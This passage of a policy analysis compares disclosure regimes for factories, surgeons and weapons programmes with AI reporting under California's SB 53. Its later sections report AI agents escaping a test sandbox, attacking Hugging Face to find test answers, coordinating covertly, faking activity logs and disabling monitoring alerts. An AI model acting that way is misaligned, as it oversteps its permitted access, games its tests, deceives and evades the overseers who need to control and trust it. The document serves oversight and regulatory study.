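It is also uncertain how long the benefits of planning last. A factory's first plan should find the cheapest savings, such as fixing a leaking valve or dropping a solvent it doesn't need. By the fifth, the planner may have little left to suggest and simply update the dates. Baker and colleagues note that few studies of disclosure have followed its effects over time. Their finding of four years' improvement in water is encouraging, but a water supplier has to disclose new violations every year, whereas a factory can keep writing plans that lead to no changes.

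Studies of environmental management systems, the internal rules companies adopt to set environmental goals and check progress, show that companies can comply on paper without performing better. Coglianese and Nash cite research on British sites where the systems came with better record-keeping and more staff training, but no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. Car assembly plants with such systems performed no better than plants without them. Most of the studies they review do link the systems to better environmental performance, but many of the companies adopted them voluntarily, and better-run companies may have been more willing to do so. One wood-products company introduced its system after the government had sued it over air pollution, so the lawsuit may explain any later improvement.

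### When the figures improve but conduct does not

A factory's reported releases of toxic chemicals can fall much faster than its actual releases. Reporting laws usually exempt a plant that uses less than a certain amount of a chemical. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, and a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 1,000 of them. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and its releases fall in proportion, it still releases about 940 pounds. But it no longer has to report them, so they disappear from the public figures, and a cut of about 6% looks like a cut of 100%.

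Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts may have come from plants that dropped below the reporting thresholds and stopped reporting. When she sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the thresholds put them in the wrong group up to 45% of the time. These are upper estimates for one state, and thresholds leave at least 60% of the decline unexplained. They still weaken the evidence on planning laws, which relies on companies' own reports of their releases. Bennear's earlier study did examine whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals, which would be one sign that they were dropping below the thresholds.

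Report cards for heart surgeons had a worse result, because they changed conduct harmfully. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look incompetent. But a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that the state's data leave out.

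A hospital could lower its published death rate by turning away high-risk patients if the state's data can't tell them apart from low-risk ones. Suppose it operates on 80 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. It should expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. If it turns away ten of the high-risk patients, it should expect 2.6 deaths among 90 operations, or about 2.9%. But if those ten each have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, two of them will probably die instead of one, and total expected deaths rise to 4.6.

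*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found a pattern like this in the records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, measuring how ill patients were by their hospital spending in the previous year. After report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill on this measure than the trend elsewhere would suggest. Deaths within a year of surgery fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had found similar falls in New York and concluded that care had improved.

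To find out whether it had, Dranove and colleagues looked at everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, about 1.8 million people, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals cannot easily choose these patients, because a heart attack is an emergency. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and gained slightly. Patients who had been in hospital during the previous year did worse, and their chance of returning with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending also rose. In an earlier survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates.

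The report cards did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The study covers at most four years of report cards. Over a longer period, poor surgeons might improve or lose their patients, so the evidence shows early harm but doesn't establish that report cards are harmful in the long run.

### What separates success from failure

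All these laws, including the one that harmed patients, produced figures that people could compare, so it also matters whether an organisation can improve its figures without improving its work. A mining company does not decide what inspectors write down, and a water supplier can't refuse to serve a town whose water is hard to treat, but a surgeon can turn patients away and a factory can drop just below a threshold.

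Someone has to be able to check the reported data. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution-prevention plans and toxic releases, closer monitoring could push reported releases either up or down, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. A rise might be a good sign if companies were reporting pollution they had previously left out. Verification also matters in Lupia and McCubbins's game, in which a penalty deters lying only if the lie might be exposed.

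An audience that can respond helps but is not always essential. Investors could sell shares in a dangerous mining company, so its managers had reason to care. Water customers had little power to respond, yet violations fell. This fits poorly with Fung, Graham and Weil's theory that disclosure works through its users' reactions, and it supports Coglianese and Lazer's view that preparing a document can itself be useful. Coglianese and Nash describe a similar effect when companies first had to publish their toxic releases. Some managers were shocked to find their company near the top of the national list and began setting goals and monitoring progress.

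### Public and confidential reports

The mine safety records had already been public for a decade when Congress moved them into financial reports, yet the move still affected conduct. Making the water reports more prominent, however, added little. This may be because mining companies already had the safety data and lacked only an incentive to act on it, while many water suppliers may have been reviewing a whole year's results together for the first time.

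The case for confidentiality is that companies may be franker if the public can't see what they write. The surgeons' report cards lend this some support. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards?* (2012), a Healthcare Economist blog post reviewing the research, concludes that report cards improve quality only when they are public, but that publication is also associated with surgeons selecting their patients. On this reading, confidentiality reduces both the pressure to manipulate the figures and the pressure to improve. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because the post draws on only a few studies of a single profession.

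The planning laws are a better example of private reporting that may have worked, since companies reported on their planning to the state and not to customers or investors. But the same companies also had to publish their toxic releases, so a manager who ignored the plan could expect neighbours and journalists to see the result. Private plans may therefore be enough when there is a public measure of what they are supposed to achieve.

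### Applying the conditions to weapons and AI

A weapon programme's unit cost meets the conditions fairly well, but the internal-use risk summary that California requires from AI developers meets almost none of them.

| Condition | Weapon programme's unit cost | Internal-use risk summary in California |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Dollars per item, though partly a forecast | No common measure; the developer chooses its tests |
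| Audience able to respond | Congress can cut the budget | Cal OES has no duty to review it and cannot order changes to a model |
| Data that others can check | GAO reviews programmes, and the final bills eventually arrive | No outside audit |
| Public or confidential | Mostly public | Confidential |

The biggest problem with unit cost is that the Pentagon can change it without managing the programme any better. It can change how many items it plans to buy, as the Marine Corps reportedly did when it cut a helicopter order to avoid a Nunn-McCurdy breach. It can also make optimistic forecasts, because the unit cost of a programme halfway through development depends partly on future spending, whereas the injuries that mining companies report have already happened.

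Pressure to improve one figure can also harm things the figure doesn't measure. A manager might save money by cutting tests or accepting a less capable weapon, much as the report cards led surgeons to avoid patients who needed help. SARs covered schedule and performance as well as cost, which made such trade-offs easier to detect. However, Congress dropped performance from the test for quarterly reports in 1984.

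Evidence from other fields therefore makes it plausible that SARs encouraged some managers to control costs, particularly in programmes close to a legal limit. It gives less reason to expect an effect where Congress wants the weapon at almost any price. Shareholders can sell their stake in a mining company that reports a bad safety record, but a legislator whose district has a factory making the weapon may respond to a cost overrun by voting for more money.

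The main hope is that AI developers learn something by preparing the summary, as water suppliers may have done. Frontier AI also suits a law that makes companies plan, for reasons beyond the two that Coglianese and Lazer gave. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, report that, in one model, such laws are preferable when the size of the risk is uncertain and when the regulator would need a lot of information to write conventional rules.

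But writing the summary may teach a developer very little, since SB 53 requires it only to summarise assessments, and any learning comes from the assessments themselves. A small water supplier that had never reviewed its results for the year could discover a problem by compiling them, whereas a company with its own safety team has probably discovered most of what it will discover before it starts writing to Cal OES. The summary could still help if it brought a finding to the attention of a senior executive who would otherwise not have seen it.

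Developers can also make a summary look better in ways that resemble those of the factories and surgeons. A company could train a model with slightly less computing power than SB 53's threshold and owe no summary of its risks, however capable the model was. It could also assess its models in their safest uses, such as drafting documents, and examine less closely a model that runs experiments with little supervision. Every statement in the summary might still be true, so an official would have to know which models and uses the company had left out, just as Dranove and colleagues had to look at the patients who did not have surgery.

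New York and Illinois meet more of the conditions. New York's summaries can reach a larger and more powerful audience, and Illinois's audits will provide some checking. But neither state gives outsiders a common measure of how dangerous a developer's models are.

### Risks that have not yet caused harm

The successful laws dealt with frequent harms. Miners are injured and water suppliers exceed contaminant limits every year, so researchers could count the cases and see whether a new duty reduced the total. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes that have not happened. Coglianese makes the general point in *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation* that a regulator can't use loss of life to measure how well a company prevents disasters, because that is the outcome the regulator is trying to avoid.

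A record without disasters is also weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After five years, the careless developer has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careful one a 99.5% chance, so an overseer comparing their records would most likely see no difference.

Disasters are rare in the chemical industry too, but it has far more sites. Coglianese notes that US rules on accident planning cover more than 70,000 facilities. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would be about seven a year on average, and regulators could tell within several years whether a new rule had halved the number. If six AI developers faced the same odds, the average wait for a single accident would be more than 1,600 years. The odds for AI may be much higher,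 but nobody would want enough accidents to happen to measure them.

The analogy with mines and water is therefore useful for AI only if there are warning signs to count before a catastrophe. A water supplier commits a violation when a contaminant passes the limit, whether or not anyone falls ill, and a citation for a mine safety violation comes before most accidents. For AI, overseers could measure how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards, how long a developer takes to fix a weakness it knows about, or how often a model evades monitoring during ordinary use.

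Reducing those numbers might not reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers had doubted that fewer citations would mean safer mines, and Christensen and colleagues could answer that doubt because they also had data on injuries. The British sites with environmental management systems had better records and training but no fewer accidents. An AI regulator that saw safeguards improve in tests would have no count of catastrophes to check whether the improvement meant real protection or only better test scores.

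## How often reports should be required

Warning signs are useful only if they reach an overseer while it can still act. How soon they arrive depends on how often reports are due and how long each takes to prepare.

### The longest possible delay

A periodic report describes how things stood on a cut-off date and arrives some time later. If something changes just after the cut-off, it won't be reported until the next report, which has a cut-off date a full interval later and then takes time to prepare. An overseer can therefore be unaware of a change for as long as the reporting interval plus the preparation time.

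Each quarterly SAR covered about 90 days, and the U.S. Code allowed the Pentagon another 45 days to deliver it, so the longest delay in reporting a change was about 135 days. If a programme office learned on 1 April that an engine needed a redesign, the first report to cover the problem would be the one for the quarter ending on 30 June, which was due on 14 August. If changes are equally likely on any day, the average delay is half the quarter plus the 45 days allowed for delivery, or about 90 days.

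The annual SAR described programmes as they stood on 31 December and was due 30 days after the budget, which the president should send by early February. That left about 65 days for preparation, so a change in early January could take about 430 days to appear in an annual report. The Pentagon sent the 2020 reports in late May, which raises the figure to about 510 days. It sent none in 2021, so a change in early January 2020 might not have appeared in an annual report until September 2022, nearly 33 months later. Steep cost growth or a long schedule delay should have reached Congress sooner in a quarterly report, but smaller changes could wait for the annual one.

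California's SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an internal-use risk summary after the period it covers (Counsel Stack, 2025), so any preparation time is an assumption. Thirty days seems reasonable, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, and a developer would also have to write the summary and get it approved.

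| Report | Interval | Preparation time | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly SAR | 90 days | 45 days, the legal limit | 135 days |
| Annual SAR | 365 days | About 65 days, if the budget was on time | 430 days |
| California summary, default schedule | 90 days | 30 days, assumed | 120 days |
| California summary, if the developer chooses a yearly schedule | 365 days | 30 days, assumed | 395 days |

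Even on the default schedule, the delay in California could be far longer than 120 days if a company assesses its models less often than it reports. Suppose it assesses them once a year, takes 30 days to do so, and finishes just after sending a quarterly summary. A change that narrowly missed the previous assessment would wait 365 days for the next one, 30 days for the results and 90 days for the next summary, a total of 485 days. A law that sets the interval between summaries but not between assessments therefore doesn't cap the delay.

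More frequent reports also bring diminishing returns. If Congress had halved the SAR's interval to 45 days, programme offices would have had to write twice as many reports, but the longest delay would have fallen by only a third, from 135 days to 90. Cutting the preparation time from 45 days to 15 would have reduced the delay to 105 days without any extra reports. With monthly reports and 45 days of preparation, programme offices would have had to start each report before finishing the last.

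Real delays will often be longer, because these figures assume that the organisation notices a change on the day it happens and includes it in the next report, and that somebody reads the report as soon as it arrives.

### How quickly weapons and AI change

Major weapon programmes now take just over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, according to GAO. A delay of 135 days is about 3% of that time, and 430 days is about 10%. For most programmes in most years, an annual report is probably frequent enough to show cost trends. The exceptions are the months before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as signing a production contract. One report a month before the contract is signed is more useful than three afterwards, so the timing of a report can matter as much as the interval between reports.

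AI changes much faster. The first International AI Safety Report, which governments had requested to inform policy, came out in January 2025. Its leaders published an interim update that October because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted that systems that could "reason" through a problem were a recent development in January and were in everyday use by October.

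The best-known measure of the pace is METR's "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time, so a model with a two-hour time horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

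Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons multiply by 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. METR (2026) gave its earlier estimate as a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is much slower growth.

| Time between reports | Growth if time horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
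|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

Preparation time adds to this. At the current pace, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.1 over California's longest delay of 120 days, and by a factor of about 12 over 395 days. To limit growth to one doubling, the interval and preparation time together could not exceed about 110 days. A company that needed 30 days to prepare would have to report about every 80 days, which is close to California's default of three months. Yearly reports would be far too infrequent to meet this limit, even at the older, slower rate.

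A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system can work by itself. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Users can't safely hand over every task below that length, because a 50% success rate is too low for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Time horizons also vary greatly by subject. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, according to a January post on the measure's limits by one of its main creators (METR, 2026). The tasks also have clearer instructions than real work, and a computer can usually check the results.

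METR's latest update included some tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. When asked to design new AI evaluations, for instance, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.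 A tenfold increase in the time horizon over a year therefore means that models can complete tasks ten times as long, but it doesn't mean that they have become ten times as capable or dangerous.

Progress on companies' own work may be slower than the benchmark suggests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show messier work and much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. But even OpenAI's internal figures change quickly enough to make a yearly report out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, or roughly ten percentage points a quarter. An overseer relying on a year-old figure, whether from the benchmark or OpenAI's own data, would badly underestimate how much of the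 company's research AI could do.

### What frequent reporting costs

Frequent reporting has drawbacks, so an overseer should not necessarily require reports as often as it can read them. The best evidence on these drawbacks comes from company financial reports, because governments have changed the required interval several times and researchers can measure what companies did next.

Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, studied American companies between 1950 and 1970, when they moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. Companies that began to report more often cut their investment substantially compared with others. Short-sighted management best fitted the evidence as an explanation. A new factory adds to costs now and may not earn anything for years, so a manager who faces investors every three months has a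 reason to delay building it.

Britain's experience was different. It required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014, and Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found that neither introducing nor dropping the requirement had much effect on investment. This may be because the British rules asked for a fairly short statement, which could be largely narrative, instead of full quarterly accounts. Dropping the requirement may also have had little effect because many British companies still report quarterly by choice, as EIN Presswire's *The End of Quarterly Reporting in the United States?* notes.

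The American study shows that frequent reporting can distort decisions, and the British study shows that it doesn't always do so. The British case is more recent, but its reports were lighter, so it is weak evidence about the effects of detailed quarterly accounts and better evidence about the effects of short ones. Its results are therefore encouraging for anyone who wants a brief quarterly report from AI developers.

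The harm in the American study also depended on investors, who could sell shares after a disappointing quarter. Nobody can trade on a confidential summary sent to Cal OES, so it should put much less pressure on managers to look good every three months. Public risk reports are closer to company accounts in this respect. A developer that expected bad publicity might postpone a demanding safety test until after the cut-off date, as a manager might postpone building a factory. Neither study measured effects on safety testing.

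In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of the three quarterly ones it has required since 1970. A large company would still have 40 days to file after the period ended, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). An event in early January could then take about 220 days to appear in a regular report, compared with 130 now.

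The SEC proposes optional half-yearly reporting partly because it hopes companies would have "less distraction from running the day-to-day business" and give more attention to strategy and new products, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*. The savings would matter most to small companies, which have few staff to spare. Opponents are more worried about what investors would miss. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that three professional bodies for investment advisers and analysts warned that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients.

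*200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page from the group Keep It Quarterly, reports more than 200,000 public comments on the proposal, 99% of them opposed. The group was asking people to write in, so the total reflects the strength of the campaign more than the views of investors in general. The SEC has continued regardless. The change was still a proposal as of late November, and the law firm A&O Shearman, in its review *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), expects final rules on the agency's main projects in early 2027.

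According to an article on Mondaq, most large and medium-sized companies will probably keep reporting quarterly even if the SEC lets them report less often, because investors expect it and loan agreements often require it. Under the SEC's proposal, a company would have to announce its choice by ticking a box on a public form, and could not change it until the next fiscal year. Investors could then mark down the shares of a company that chose to report less often. SB 53 also lets California developers choose their reporting interval, but a developer's choice is private, and no shareholders or lenders are watching for its summary.

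### What triggers catch and what they miss

An event-triggered report doesn't have to wait for the next cut-off date, so its longest delay is the time the organisation takes to notice the event plus the time it has to file. If a developer in California discovers a critical safety incident on the day it happens, Cal OES should know within 15 days, compared with up to 120 for something that appears only in a quarterly summary. But if the developer takes six months to discover the incident, the 15-day deadline makes little difference.

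Triggers also miss whatever their drafters did not list, including slow changes with no single event to report. The release of a new model is the most common trigger in the American state laws, yet some of the most important recent changes took place in models that nobody outside their developers could use. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, when METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it had test scores for three internal models that outperformed every public one. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the overall rate of progress had not changed, but that argument no longer worked once the internal models were included. A regulator that received reports only at each release would have seen only the less informative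 public models.

A capability threshold could solve this problem, because it requires a report when a model becomes able to do something, whether or not the company releases it, but it is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. METR's error bars on time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the apparent date of crossing by 3.6 months, which is longer than the interval between quarterly reports. Some estimates are much less certain. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the legal threshold had been eight hours, the company and the regulator could both have cited METR's estimate while disagreeing about whether a report was due.

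The tests may also be too easy. METR warned that its previous set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If a law had required a report once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, METR could not have reliably tested for that threshold until it added longer tasks.

A threshold on the wrong measure can fail in a way that is harder to notice. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, as a common measure. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but notes that OpenAI's own figures show similar perplexity for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, including those that taught models to reason. A report triggered only by better perplexity would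 therefore have missed one of the largest advances in the field. Scores also depend on technical choices, such as how a developer divides text into units, so two companies' scores may not be comparable.

When a threshold depends on judgement, the organisation making the judgement may not want to file the report. Anthropic has committed to extra security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it reported that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's researchers then spent 11 weeks examining the claim and estimated that, as of October, progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

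Anthropic may have been right in August, since a fast-moving company can cross a threshold in two months. It also invited METR to check, which a company trying to hide the answer would be unlikely to do. But a range of 1.3 to 3 includes values well below the threshold and well above it. When the evidence is this uncertain, a rule that requires a report only after a threshold has clearly been crossed could leave an overseer waiting while experts argue.

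### Live access to data

The overseer could instead look at the organisation's data whenever it liked. With no reporting interval and little preparation time, the delay could in principle fall almost to zero. But somebody would still have to look at the data, recognise what matters and work out what it means. The data may also be older than they appear, as the yearly funding figures in the Pentagon's planned database would have been.

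METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing to live access in frontier AI. Four researchers had access to internal test scores and data on training, and interviewed staff. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it will give six METR employees access to its premises and researchers similar to what its own staff have. Such access lets outsiders ask about things a written summary leaves out, and follow up an odd result on the day they find it.

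It still took the researchers 11 weeks, nearly a full quarter, to reach their conclusions. Continuous access gave them the data sooner but didn't make the analysis faster. Anthropic also removed much of the strongest evidence from the public version, saying competitors could use it, so readers had to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic decides whether METR gets access at all, which gives METR a reason to be tactful, like an auditor that wants to be rehired. Mother Jones contrasts this arrangement with that of bank examiners, who have much more rigorous standards of independence.

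Live access may also leave the regulator without a dated statement to hold the organisation to, and a company can say that the regulator could have seen the problem all along. Live access is therefore better for checking reports than for replacing them.

### Combining short reports with triggers

Lawmakers have repeatedly required both periodic reports and reports triggered by specific events. American companies file quarterly accounts but must also disclose certain major events, usually within four business days. New York's AI law will also require both kinds of report. The two work well together because periodic reports show gradual changes that no trigger would catch, and triggered reports disclose sudden changes without a three-month wait.

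Periodic reports also make the absence of an incident report more informative. If every quarterly report must state whether any trigger has been met since the previous report, a company that hides an incident has to make a false statement as well as leave the incident unreported. The false statement gives the state something definite to penalise, and the employee who signs the report has a reason to ask questions before signing.

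A periodic report can do this job and still be quite short. It might name the most capable model in internal use, give that model's results on a fixed set of tests, and list any changes and any triggers that have been met. The company would write a full assessment once a year and whenever a trigger required it. Short reports are also quicker to prepare, which reduces the other part of the delay.

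The combination saves more work when the subject changes slowly. Suppose a full report takes 20 staff days and a short one takes two. Four full reports a year would take 80 staff days, while one full report and three short ones would take 26. Each trigger requires another full report, so the combination takes less time only if there are no more than two triggers a year. A weapon programme might go years without a cost increase large enough to trigger a report. But if an AI developer had to write a full report every time its best model's time horizon doubled, it would write about three extra reports a year at the current pace, and the total would rise to 86 staff days. For AI, then, the main reason to use the combination is earlier warning.

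The drafters also have to decide what a trigger measures change against. If each new model scores 1.4 times as high as the last on a test, a trigger that requires the score to double from one model to the next will never go off, even though the score grows about 2.7 times over three such steps. The Pentagon's quarterly reports had a similar gap, because they measured cost growth only within a single fiscal year. Measuring from the last full assessment would account for cumulative gains, provided the developer kept using the same test.

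## What frontier AI reporting has shown so far

A developer that has followed SB 53's default schedule since January 2026 should have sent Cal OES three internal-use risk summaries by now. The public cannot check whether any have arrived, because the summaries are confidential and the act does not require Cal OES to disclose how many it has received. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

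Outsiders can learn more from the documents that developers publish, because anyone can compare a company's framework with its system cards. The incident rules had a serious test in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked another company.

### What Cal OES receives and who reads it

Developers send their summaries through an online portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES. Members of the public can use the same portal to confidentially report a critical safety incident.

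An incident report can be very short. The copy of the act on Counsel Stack lists only four required items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list questions such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard it was for a model to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it missed earlier warnings. They want agencies to have the power to investigate and write more detailed reporting rules.

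Cal OES's reporting page does not give the number or qualifications of the staff who read the filings. At least one specialist, Michael Chen, has joined the agency. He wrote the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53 with Ziosi and eleven others. The attorney general, who enforces the act, announced plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

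The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step but concludes that California still needs more capacity to evaluate developers' claims and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These criticisms come from people who broadly support the law. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, helped lead the state study that SB 53 drew on. Another author has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, so the report isn't entirely independent of the industry either.

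Cal OES's annual summaries, due from January 2027, only have to cover incidents that meet the legal definition. Cal OES believes July's attack did not meet it, so the first summary could leave out the year's best-known AI incident.

### How the July attack became public

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

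*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. A week later, Reuters and Wired stories collected by the AI Incident Database reported that the agents had also compromised a Modal Labs customer and several other accounts. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference in August that the agents had worked together through message boards.

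Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed unauthorised access by their systems too. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a supposedly simulated environment, which gave Claude real internet access. Claude then used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

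| What the public learned | Who revealed it | How |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | Victim's announcement |
| The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI, 21 July | Voluntary publication |
| Claude had broken into three organisations | Anthropic, July | Voluntary publication |
| OpenAI's agents had worked together through message boards | OpenAI staff, August | Voluntary disclosure at a conference |
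| OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs | METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, late August | Outside review at OpenAI's invitation |
| OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters, by September | Journalism |

No periodic or mandatory incident report is known to have revealed any of these facts. Some officials may have learned more privately, since OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

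A quarterly summary would have been too slow to reveal the attack. On the default schedule, the first summary after 11 July was due around 1 October, 82 days later, whereas OpenAI went public after ten days. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, and it could have used a summary due at the start of July to warn Cal OES before the attack. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI assessed that activity or told the state about it.

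Voluntary publication was fast but selective. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of OpenAI's conduct, which an overseer would most need to know about.

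### Why California did not require an incident report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The attack had caused no reported deaths or injuries, which ruled out the categories that require actual harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

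In July, Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions for that category. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The deception must also take place outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". On Arnold and Llerena's reading, OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. That is closer to the text than KQED's report that the condition exempts the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was that the incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

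The evidence of deception became much stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had testified more than two weeks earlier, so Cal OES gave its view before the best evidence was public. That view may still be right, because the condition about catastrophic risk still applies.

An OpenAI disclosure from October may fit the definition better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were not in a test environment. If they used deception, and if the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to report it. Incident reports are exempt from public records law, so outsiders cannot find out whether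 OpenAI filed one.

Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That concern is reasonable because too many reports can hide the important ones, but the attorney general's office counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI, and an agency could easily read 80 short notices. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure, even if no one is hurt. A company could send a simple notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem. They also favour periodic reports on models that the public can't use, partly because these give companies less reason to rush their assessments before a release.

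### What the authorities did

The authorities who acted had learned of the attack from public announcements, and they relied largely on laws other than SB 53. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company preserve its records, protect employees who report misconduct and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

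California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. He sued it on 16 November, alleging that the company had endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he is using the state's Unfair Competition Law and a claim of public nuisance, neither of which was written for AI. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 provides for fines instead, and it has no general requirement that companies test their models safely.

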